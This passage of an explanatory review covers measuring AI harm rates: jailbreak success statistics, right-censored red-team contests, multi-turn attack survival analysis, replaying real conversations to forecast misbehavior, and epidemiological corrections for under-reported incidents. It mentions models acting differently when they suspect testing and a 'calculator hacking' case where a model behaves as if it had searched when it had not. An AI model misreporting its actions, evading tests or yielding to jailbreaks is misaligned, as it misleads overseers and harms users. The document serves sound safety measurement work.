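| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

Fitting the top ten is clearly better, but the errors are still large. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors probably accounts for much of the 50-fold average error. In a smaller experiment that sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method's average error was only about 1.5-fold.

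The forecast also uses only ten data points, so it depends on which queries happen to be in the test set. Averaging over many test sets roughly halved the error in the share of queries above a threshold, but a developer normally has only one set.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same process generated both. Real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and people find new uses for more capable models. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. They also did not forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require six.

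Later work has improved parts of the method without settling this question. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates individual elicitation probabilities more precisely, which could make the fitted line more reliable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to closely forecast the worst query in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, so a random split would put versions of almost every request in both parts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the method to agents that are not language models, again using a random split to simulate deployment. None of these experiments compares a forecast with what happened after a release.

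### Attackers who stop before they succeed

Jailbreak tests are also subject to right-censoring, as fatality estimates are when some patients are still ill. If an attacker stops after an hour without success, a longer attack might still have worked.

Suppose 100 people try to jailbreak a model. In the first hour 20 succeed, and 40 of the others then quit. Of the 40 who continue, 20 succeed in the second hour. The raw success rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The Kaplan-Meier method, used earlier for SARS patients, instead counts only the people still trying in each hour, of whom 80% fail in the first hour and 50% in the second:

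**success within two hours = 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60%**

This estimate is right only if the people who quit would have done as well as those who stayed. The true success rate could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the people who quit would have succeeded, to 80%, if all of them would have.

People who quit may be much less skilled than those who continue. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzed a ten-day contest in which people tried to break AI safeguards. Of 217 active entrants, 170 attempted the final task and 74 solved it, or 44% of those who tried. Applying that rate to the other 47 would be a mistake, because all of them had solved fewer than ten of the eleven tasks, and only one of the 46 entrants in that group who attempted the final task solved it. Among entrants with at least ten solutions, 73 of 124 succeeded. If the 47 had done as well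 as the 46, they would have added about one success, for an overall rate of 35%.

The 98% success rate on the easiest task also leaves out anyone who tried and failed at everything, because it covers only "active" participants, meaning those who solved at least one task. Of the 504 registrants, 287 never solved one.

A time-limited test can make a model look secure when it only takes longer to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but a one-hour test would probably have missed the one that took 7 hours.

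When testers found no reusable jailbreak, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a lower limit on the cost of finding one instead of a pass. It lists that cost as more than $14,200, with 95% confidence. The figure assumes a budget-conscious attacker who tries a fixed pool of methods one at a time, so someone with a new method might pay less.

Automated tests can avoid the problem of discouraged attackers giving up, because the researchers decide when to stop. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate how many replies a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They set a maximum number of replies for each prompt before sampling begins. They can set it higher for prompts that look risky, but they cannot change it after seeing the replies, because stopping would then depend on the outcome. The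 method gives each prompt a lower bound on the number of replies before an unsafe one, calibrated to hold for a chosen share of new prompts, such as about 90%.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) develops similar limits for agents whose tasks arrive one after another, including limits on the number of steps before a policy violation. Its guarantee holds on average across all tasks, so the limits could be wrong much more often for a particular kind of task.

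Predicting what would happen with more attempts is harder. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the success probabilities of different requests and uses it to predict success after many attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* applied an adapted version to new data, but the prediction did not match the measured result used to check it. Some requests succeeded almost every time while many others rarely did, and a single curve could not represent both groups. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that in any finite test set, the end of the curve depends on the single hardest prompt. That part of the curve may therefore not represent a larger population of prompts.

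### How risk changes during a conversation

Researchers also use survival analysis to study whether and when a model fails. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks. An automated attacker tried up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns each, and stopped at the first success. The study treated a prompt as right-censored if all ten plans failed.

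Because every unsuccessful run stopped at the same point, the Kaplan-Meier estimate after ten plans equals the raw success rate. The method still shows how quickly attacks succeed. Talokar and colleagues add up the success rates after one plan, two plans and so on up to ten. If half the attacks on a model succeed with the first plan and the rest never do, the total is 5. If that half succeeds only with the tenth plan, the total is 0.5, although the final success rate is 50% in both cases.

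Agents were also scored on how much of each harmful task they completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 16% with a single prompt, 28% with up to five plans and 32% with up to ten. Most of the increase came within the first five plans, but a test with only one prompt would have found half as much harmful assistance as a test with up to ten plans.

The researchers compared languages using *hazard ratios*, which compare the chance that the next plan succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash had a higher hazard in Urdu than in English (interval for the ratio: 1.18 to 2.08). Attacks on Qwen3-Next had a lower hazard in Telugu than in English (0.44 to 0.74). There were no clear differences for GPT-5.1. So a success rate measured in English could be too high or too low for users of another language, depending on the model.

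In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied a milder failure, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user challenges it. They analyzed 36,951 turns from nine models and treated conversations as censored if the model was still correct after eight challenges. Sudden changes between one user message and the next sharply increased the risk of an error. A large total change over the conversation was associated with lower risk, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models adapt. Selection could also explain this result, because only conversations that have already survived several challenges can accumulate much change.

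For harmful requests, the risk of an unsafe reply can rise steeply as a conversation continues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful objectives. Most first replies were safe, but in longer conversations the share of safe replies fell as low as 15%. A failure rate based only on first replies can therefore greatly understate the rate per session for persistent attackers.

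### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

An *attack success rate* is often the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works, so it rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the rate is about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 392.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. They also sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The graders and settings differed somewhat, but much of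 the jailbreak methods' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

Even with equal numbers of attempts, an analyst can't infer the rate of harmful replies from the success rate per request. One model might always comply with 20 out of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while another complies with each of the 100 requests 20% of the time. Both give harmful replies 20% of the time, but after 49 attempts per request, the first has complied at least once with 20% of the requests and the second with almost all of them. To estimate harmful replies in ordinary use, an analyst would need the rate per reply for each request, weighted by how often people make that request.

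*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter definition of success, counting a jailbreak as successful only if every attempt works. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of working, the success rate is 3% under this definition, compared with 97% if one success is enough. The strict definition is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, and the looser one for estimating whether a persistent attacker will eventually get through.

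The choice of grader can affect the measured success rate as much as the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three models with 50 harmful requests. One method had a success rate of 96% when the grader only checked for standard refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies contained neither a refusal nor an answer to the request. Across all eight methods, the average success rate was 68% with the phrase check, 20% with a trained classifier and 27% with the language model.

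A ranking in the same study reversed when the attempt limits changed. One method led another by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 replies per request and the other only one. When both could generate five, the first method trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also simplified how the first method searched for a successful attack, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

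More attempts also give the grader more chances to raise a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2. None succeeded with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request, half succeeded according to the language model grader and all succeeded according to the phrase check. Some replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several graders with human judgments and found that some agreed with people much better than others. A grader with good overall accuracy can still make a comparison between systems unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and a grader is 80% accurate on each. Its estimated failure rates are 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

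The requests used in attack tests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable, so a high "attack success rate" on these prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Even a valid success rate covers only sessions in which someone attacks the model. Estimating jailbreaks in ordinary use requires another factor:

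**jailbreaks per session = share of sessions with an attack × success rate in those sessions**

If 1 session in 1,000 contains an attack and 20% of those attacks succeed, then 1 session in 5,000 contains a successful attack. Tests can estimate the 20% success rate, but the share of sessions with an attack has to come from records of real use.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid separately estimating the share of attacks by testing a new model on a random sample of real conversations, which contains attacks and ordinary requests in their natural proportions. Using real conversations also helps with the problem that models often suspect they are being tested and may then behave differently.

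*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's rate of misbehavior. The researchers take conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

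The replays looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. When GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the real-conversation rate.

The replays were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among 13 cases in which the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. Predicting the size of the change was harder, as some of the results for GPT-5.4 show:

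| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The replay forecast was too low for six of the nine kinds of prohibited content that the difficult prompts also covered. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and they may be able to fix those differences.

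Assuming that rates would stay the same also worked well. For GPT-5.4, replays gave a better forecast than the previous model's rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Among the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, replays were better for eight out of 11. A developer cannot know in advance which rates will change, but replays are most useful when a new model differs greatly from the old one.

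Not all of these were true predictions, because the researchers revised the software after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Their original forecasts, made before the release, did not beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The forecast and the "actual" rate come from the same grader, so a grader that missed half of all cases would halve both figures without making the forecast look wrong.

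Rates also changed while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed between successive models. Updates to OpenAI's instructions for the model explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, because older ones may no longer represent what users are doing.

Even large audits will probably miss very rare failures. With a sample of about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehavior only above a rate of about 0.003%, which still allows almost 2,900 cases in 100 million replies. The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit, 0.0004%, but it assumes that one case is enough for detection. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would need ten cases to recognize a new problem, and allowed for up to ten different problems. They note that a million replays would probably miss a catastrophic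 failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate these systems' responses, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past responses, a model trying to pick out the real record was right only about half the time.

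Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, and the researchers checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT traffic, so the errors could be larger for other companies' models.

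## Which corrections carry over to AI

Once a model is deployed, an analyst can apply the corrections developed for disease outbreaks to reports of harmful behavior. Each correction fills in a missing number by assuming something about how events become reports, and some of those assumptions fit AI much better than others.

Suppose a developer releases a model and the number of sessions doubles every week. In every million sessions, 50 involve harmful behavior. People eventually report 10% of these events, always within four weeks. At the end of week four, the developer has 70 reports:

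| Week | Sessions | Harmful events | Reports that will ever arrive | Share arrived so far | Reports so far | Apparent rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 million | 200 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 million | 400 | 40 | 60% | 24 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 million | 800 | 80 | 25% | 20 | 1.25 |

The apparent rate has fallen by three-quarters, although the model behaves as it did at release. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (2020) warns that the same pattern in epidemic data creates "a dangerous illusion of an always improving outlook". Reporting lag causes the decline. Even the complete figure for week one is only a tenth of the true rate because of under-reporting.

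| Correction | What it assumes | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcasting | Reports keep arriving at the usual pace | Useful for steady streams such as user complaints; misleading after publicity or a new search |
| Adjusting for open cases | Open cases will end like closed ones | Good for attack tests with a fixed limit; poor for banned accounts |
| Capture-recapture | Being on one list does not affect the chance of being on another | Unsuitable for news-based databases; possible with records of different kinds |
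| Multipliers | The share of events that people report is known and stable | Sound only if the share comes from the same product and period |
| Random audit | Reviewers recognize harm and rarely raise false alarms | The best way to find the true rate, but it needs the developer's logs |
| Comparing periods | The bias is the same in both | Sound only if detection, publicity and the mix of harms stay the same |

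### Nowcasting a product that keeps changing

Dividing each week's reports by the share expected to have arrived so far gives 10, 20, 40 and 80 reports, which is a constant 5 per million sessions. This removes the false decline. The rate is still ten times too low, because a nowcast estimates only the reports people will eventually make.

A real developer would be less certain of the result. With only 20 reports from week four, the corrected rate for that week could be from 3 to 8 per million. Only week one has had four weeks to collect reports, so the estimated arrival share for the fourth week is based on just ten reports, two of which came in then. The records also cannot contain delays longer than four weeks, because only four weeks have passed since release. If a fifth of all reports took longer than that, every corrected figure would be a fifth too low, though the trend would still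 be flat.

Cyberattacks resemble AI incidents more closely than diseases do, because companies often discover attacks late and have reasons not to disclose them. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, merged several databases of attacks and corrected the monthly counts for reporting delays. The correction turned an apparent recent decline in attacks into an increase.

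The size of the correction was less reliable, partly because delays kept changing. Sangari and Dallal divided the delays into a short group, probably from attacks that companies noticed almost immediately, and a long group. The average short delay was under 60 days until early 2016 but had risen to around 140 days in early 2018. When they used the data available at the end of 2017 to predict the counts a year later, their predictions for the more recent months were too low. When they repeated this with the data available at the end of 2018, their predictions were mostly too high.

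*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) accounts for changing reporting delays by using only recent data. But the period still has to be long enough to include nearly all likely delays, which is difficult when developers replace their models within months. The average lag for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was 170 days, while OpenAI's replay study covered four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A period long enough to capture the slowest reports would mix several models, whose faults might take different lengths of time to discover.

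Reporting delays can also be erratic for a while and then stabilize. *Bayesian imputation of COVID-19 positive test counts for nowcasting under reporting lag* (2021) found that the share of Manchester's test results reported within two or three days was unstable in October 2020 but more predictable in November. A developer can check for this by comparing the early reports for each week with the final total for that week.

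Publicity causes a more serious problem. Suppose a television story doubles the share of week-four events that people report immediately, from 2.5% to 5%, giving the developer 40 reports for that week. Dividing by the usual 25% gives an estimate of 160 eventual reports, or 10 per million sessions, so the corrected rate appears to have doubled. If the story only made people report sooner, the total will still be 80, and the developer will discover the mistake within three weeks. If it persuaded more people to report, the total may reach 160. The nowcast of reports will then have been accurate, but waiting will not reveal that there were 800 harmful events.

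### Cases that are still open

The developer may also want to know what share of the reported cases led to serious injury. Suppose one in five does, and the injury always appears three weeks after the session. At the end of week four, only the ten cases from week one are old enough for an injury to have appeared, and two of them have led to one. Dividing those two by all 70 cases reported so far gives 3%. Dividing by only the ten cases with enough follow-up gives the correct share of 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 56%.

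The more efficient methods, such as survival analysis, assume that people who can no longer be observed would have had the same outcomes as those who remain. This is reasonable when a developer retires a model, because observation ends for all its users at once, whatever they were doing. The assumption is unreasonable for banned accounts, because staff ban the users who worry them most and then usually cannot see what those people do next, as happened with the account that OpenAI later linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. An analyst who assumed that banned users were like everyone else would probably underestimate the share of cases that end in harm.

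AI harms also lack a clear endpoint like a hospital patient's recovery or death. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice might not discover the damage for years. These corrections therefore work best in attack experiments, where researchers decide in advance how many attempts to allow and what counts as success.

### Databases that read the same news

Capture-recapture could be applied to AI because several public databases already exist, but Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources. The AI Incident Database also relies on few contributors. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, most of whom submit articles they have read.

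Suppose 40 of the rollout's 1,500 harmful events make the news. Two databases each contain a random 20 of those 40, and 10 events appear in both. The estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40, which matches the number of events that made the news but omits the other 1,460. Because the two samples of news events are independent, a check for copying between the databases would not reveal the error.

Copying between databases can also invalidate capture-recapture estimates. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, was originally going to use capture-recapture with two worldwide accident lists to estimate how many accidents all three had missed. The plan failed because the corpus had already imported both lists, so the overlap reflected how the corpus was built. A database of AI incidents that imports another's entries would have the same problem.

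Cases on one list can come from another, even when the lists are kept separately. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined estimates of how many people in England used heroin or crack cocaine. Its lists from drug treatment, arrests and probation contained 192,551 different people in total. But the police and probation services refer people to treatment, and someone arrested may be put on probation. Such a person appears on two lists because one service sent them to the other, so that overlap doesn't help estimate how many people both services missed. In AI, a journalist might learn of an incident from a database, or a company might report one to a regulator only after a journalist asks about it.

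*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists so that analysts can assess whether any two depend on each other. The English study had three lists and still could not determine this, because four statistical models with different assumptions about how the lists were connected all fitted the data perfectly. Their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000 people, and adding prison records produced an even less plausible estimate of 1.6 million. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes the underlying problem that no one can test the assumption of independence directly.

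The method is more likely to work inside a developer's own systems, where engineers know how each record is made. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether the method could count AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while interrupting the software that forwards two kinds of log. A third record showed the final state of the system the agents changed. On average, 6.8% of actions appeared in none of the three records.

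In 269 of 277 runs, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the third record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The same interruptions had removed entries from both logs, so their overlap was of little use for estimating how many entries were missing from both.

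The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the third record could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Engineers would need to study how the records are made to rule out such a connection between the gaps in the logs and those in the third record. The method also counts all actions, so someone would still have to determine which were harmful.

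### What a random audit adds

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) describes how to guarantee independence by making one of the two lists a random sample of the whole population. A person's chance of selection must not depend on whether they are already on the other list. A developer can create such a list by drawing sessions at random from its logs.

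If reviewers checked 200,000 of the rollout's 30 million sessions and found 10 harmful events, the estimated rate would be 50 per million, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 92. That interval is wide, but it excludes both the uncorrected figures and the nowcast of 5. However, one false alarm per 20,000 harmless sessions would double the estimate.

Treating the audit and the reports as two lists for capture-recapture would make the estimate worse here. The 70 reports cover less than 5% of all events, so there is a 62% chance that none of the 10 audited events is among them. The standard formula would then divide by zero. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version for small samples, known as Chapman's formula, which adds one to each number:

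**estimated total = (70 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) − 1 = 780**

The true total is 1,500, and the audit alone would have given exactly that number. Chapman's formula underestimates the total because the lists are too short for the number of events.

A better approach is to take the reported cases as known and use the audit only to estimate how many others there are. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) shows that combining a random sample with a biased list in this kind of design can be more precise than using the sample alone. The improvement depends on how many of the events the list covers. The margin of error shrinks by only about 2% with 70 of the 1,500 events reported, but it would shrink by more than half if 1,200 were already known, perhaps from a good detector.

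An audit would provide the overall rate but little information about changes from week to week. About 107,000 of the audited sessions would come from week four but only 13,000 from week one, where reviewers would expect to find less than one event. The nowcast complements the audit because it shows the weekly changes but provides little information about the overall rate. Dividing the nowcast of 5 by the audit's 50 puts the share of events that are reported at 10%, though it could be between 5% and 21% allowing only for the audit's uncertainty.

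In later weeks, the developer can multiply the corrected reports by ten without repeating the audit, as long as the share of events reported stays the same. After the television story, multiplying by ten would turn the false 10 per million into 100. A new audit of 200,000 sessions from week four could expose the mistake. It would find about 10 events. If the true rate had doubled, the chance of finding 10 or fewer would be only about 1%.

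Borrowing a multiplier from another field is much riskier. In the median study of drug reactions, doctors and others reported 6% of them. Applying that rate would raise the nowcast to 83 per million, while applying the 91% reporting rate for aircraft hitting wildlife would raise it to only 5.5 per million.

A multiplier can also become outdated when the incentives to report change. A company that reports its own model's misbehavior is often admitting a fault, while a hospital that reports a new virus usually isn't. Fear of fines discourages reporting, as Wei and Heim note, so a new penalty or legal protection can make an old multiplier wrong. Developers also have an interest in the result of an audit, so an outsider should draw the sample or recheck part of it.

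### Searching old logs again

Epidemiologists can rarely test people for an infection they had months earlier, unless someone stored their blood. But a developer that keeps its logs can use better software to recheck every week, including the first, by the same standard. This keeps improvements in detection from distorting comparisons between periods, as they often do in other studies.

A search that covers only some of the weeks creates a new distortion. Suppose the developer searches weeks one to three again and finds 140 unreported events. With the 50 already reported, that makes 190 events in 14 million sessions, or 13.6 per million. The nowcast for week four is still 5 per million, so the rate appears to have fallen by almost two-thirds, but only because nobody has searched week four again.

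These 140 events should also stay out of the nowcasting model. Their delays depend on when the developer decided to search, so they don't help predict how quickly users will report the next event. An analyst can keep the two streams separate, using complaints for the nowcast and the search results to compare weeks that the search covered in full. Neither stream includes events that left no trace in the logs.

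### Comparing periods

Mengesha and colleagues assume that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods measured the same way. The rollout supports this assumption, because people report 10% of events every week and the nowcast correctly shows no change.

The cancellation fails if the mix of events changes. Users who jailbreak a model get what they wanted, so they have little reason to complain. Suppose the rollout's 50 harmful events per million consist of 25 jailbreaks, of which 1% are reported, and 25 cases of misbehavior, of which 19% are reported. Together they produce 5 reports per million. If a new jailbreak then spreads through online forums and jailbreaks triple to 75 per million, the true rate doubles to 100, but reports rise only from 5 to 5.5. Each kind of event has the same reporting rate as before, so an analyst would have to count the two kinds separately to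 see what had happened.

Jailbreaks can also spread quickly and then stop working when the developer patches the model. Corrections that assume steady exponential growth do not fit this pattern. An audit remains valid for the weeks it covers, but its result may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. If a jailbreak appeared in week five and the developer patched it in week six, an audit of the first four weeks would miss it, and a later audit covering two months would obscure the brief spike by averaging over the whole period.

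*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure a longer trend for insurers. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on such things as banned accounts and harmful content. Its usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

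The researchers recalculated the ratio, leaving out one or two data sources at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This is good evidence that no single source produced the result, but it does not rule out a bias that affects most of the sources. If the share of harms that leave any public record had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen just as much with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database has grown. Company figures may be biased in the other direction, because better detection leads to more bans.

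The usage index may also overstate the growth in opportunities for harm, because reasoning models process far more text for the same task and this accounts for part of the 19-fold increase. In the one comparison that uses a single company's data for both quantities, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages rose 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures fell by only about 12% per message. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". The data are convincing evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents, but much weaker evidence that AI became safer to use.

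### What analysts can conclude from weak data

Researchers disagree about what to do when nobody has audited the sessions and reporting habits may have changed. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham and colleagues favor expert judgment informed partly by statistical models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not wait for precise data, so they divided the epidemic into phases and based their measures on the current phase. The six phases that Abraham and colleagues propose for AI harms would work the same way. A harm in the "rare occurrence" phase might need only monitoring, while rapid expansion would justify an immediate investigation.

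An expert can also know things that are missing from the data. In the rollout, someone who had seen the television story would distrust the sudden doubling in week four, whereas the nowcasting model would not adjust for it. But the expert could not tell how much of the increase came from the story. Another expert might disagree, and without an audit, nobody could show which of them was right. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently.

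Mengesha and colleagues want to limit this freedom. Their method begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what counts as an event and what period it covers. The analyst then estimates the trends in exposure and in the rate of harm per unit of exposure. A harm is "escalating" if both are rising and "mitigating" if exposure is rising while the rate is falling. The other two classes, "concentrating" and "receding", are for harms whose exposure is falling. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst declines to classify the trend. The researchers consider this result useful because it identifies the missing data.

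The classes are only as reliable as the corrections used to assign them. The true rate did not change between weeks three and four of the rollout, but the harm would be classed as "mitigating" based on the uncorrected reports and as "escalating" based on the nowcast with the television story. In the uncertainty model, a flat trend counts toward "unclassifiable", so an analyst with perfect data would get the same label as one with almost none. Readers therefore need to see the estimates as well as the class.

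The strictest view, based on Santoro's work on missing denominators, is that nobody should state a rate or a trend in risk without exposure data. This view is attractive because, without the session numbers, the rollout's corrected reports of 10, 20, 40 and 80 look like an eightfold increase in danger. Abraham and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that assigning a phase "requires a rate, not a count", and that unless a measure of exposure is required, their phases describe patterns of reporting rather than risk. That weakens their case for using phases where exposure is unknown, as with deepfakes.

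The strict view is right about rates, but reports are still useful for other purposes. Seventy credible reports establish that at least 70 harmful events occurred, which may be enough to justify an investigation. They can also reveal an unanticipated kind of failure. Expert judgment is well suited to deciding what to investigate, because a mistaken choice wastes some time and the investigation will provide better data. It is a poor basis for claiming that one model is safer than another. That comparison requires exposure data and either a random audit or good evidence that people report the same share of each model's failures.

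### What a report should record

Most of these corrections fail because the records lack a few basic facts. Developers can supply most of them at little cost:

| Field | What it allows an analyst to do | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Assign the event to the right week | The user, or the developer's logs |
| Date of discovery | Separate the time an event went unnoticed from the time it went undisclosed | Whoever found it |
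| Date of the report | Measure reporting lag for a nowcast | Whoever receives the report |
| Model version | Keep one model's failures out of another's rate | The developer |
| Exposure | Turn a count into a rate | The developer |
| How the case was found | Separate complaints, news stories, automatic flags, audits and log searches | Whoever files the report |

Dates need particular care. Sangari and Dallal had to exclude cyberattacks with no date of occurrence. They also found large spikes on January 1 in most years, probably because people entered that date when they knew only the year. A form should let people enter "March 2026" or "unknown" so that they don't have to invent a day. Abraham and colleagues discarded records with a report date before the incident or more than five years after it, typically 8% to 13% of the total. Some of the very late reports may have been real, and dropping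 them makes delays look shorter.

The discovery date splits the lag into two parts, and different measures could shorten each. Deadlines, such as the 24 hours to 15 days that Abraham and colleagues propose, affect only the time after discovery. More frequent searches could shorten the time before it.

Exposure should cover the same model, period and kind of use as the incidents. A user who files a complaint cannot know this figure, so the developer should publish it separately, by week and model version. It should include weeks with no incidents, since leaving those out would make the estimated rate too high.

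Databases also need compatible fields. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents, and found that their data structures differed. Without a shared case number, an analyst has to match entries by their descriptions. Theodoro found that matching agents' actions by their effects instead of by an exact identifier could make the estimated total unreliable, because different actions with the same effect looked like the same action.

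The record of how a case was found should also say whether it came from another database and whether publicity prompted the report. If many people who complained in week four of the rollout had mentioned the television story, the developer would have had reason to order an audit before announcing that the rate had doubled.
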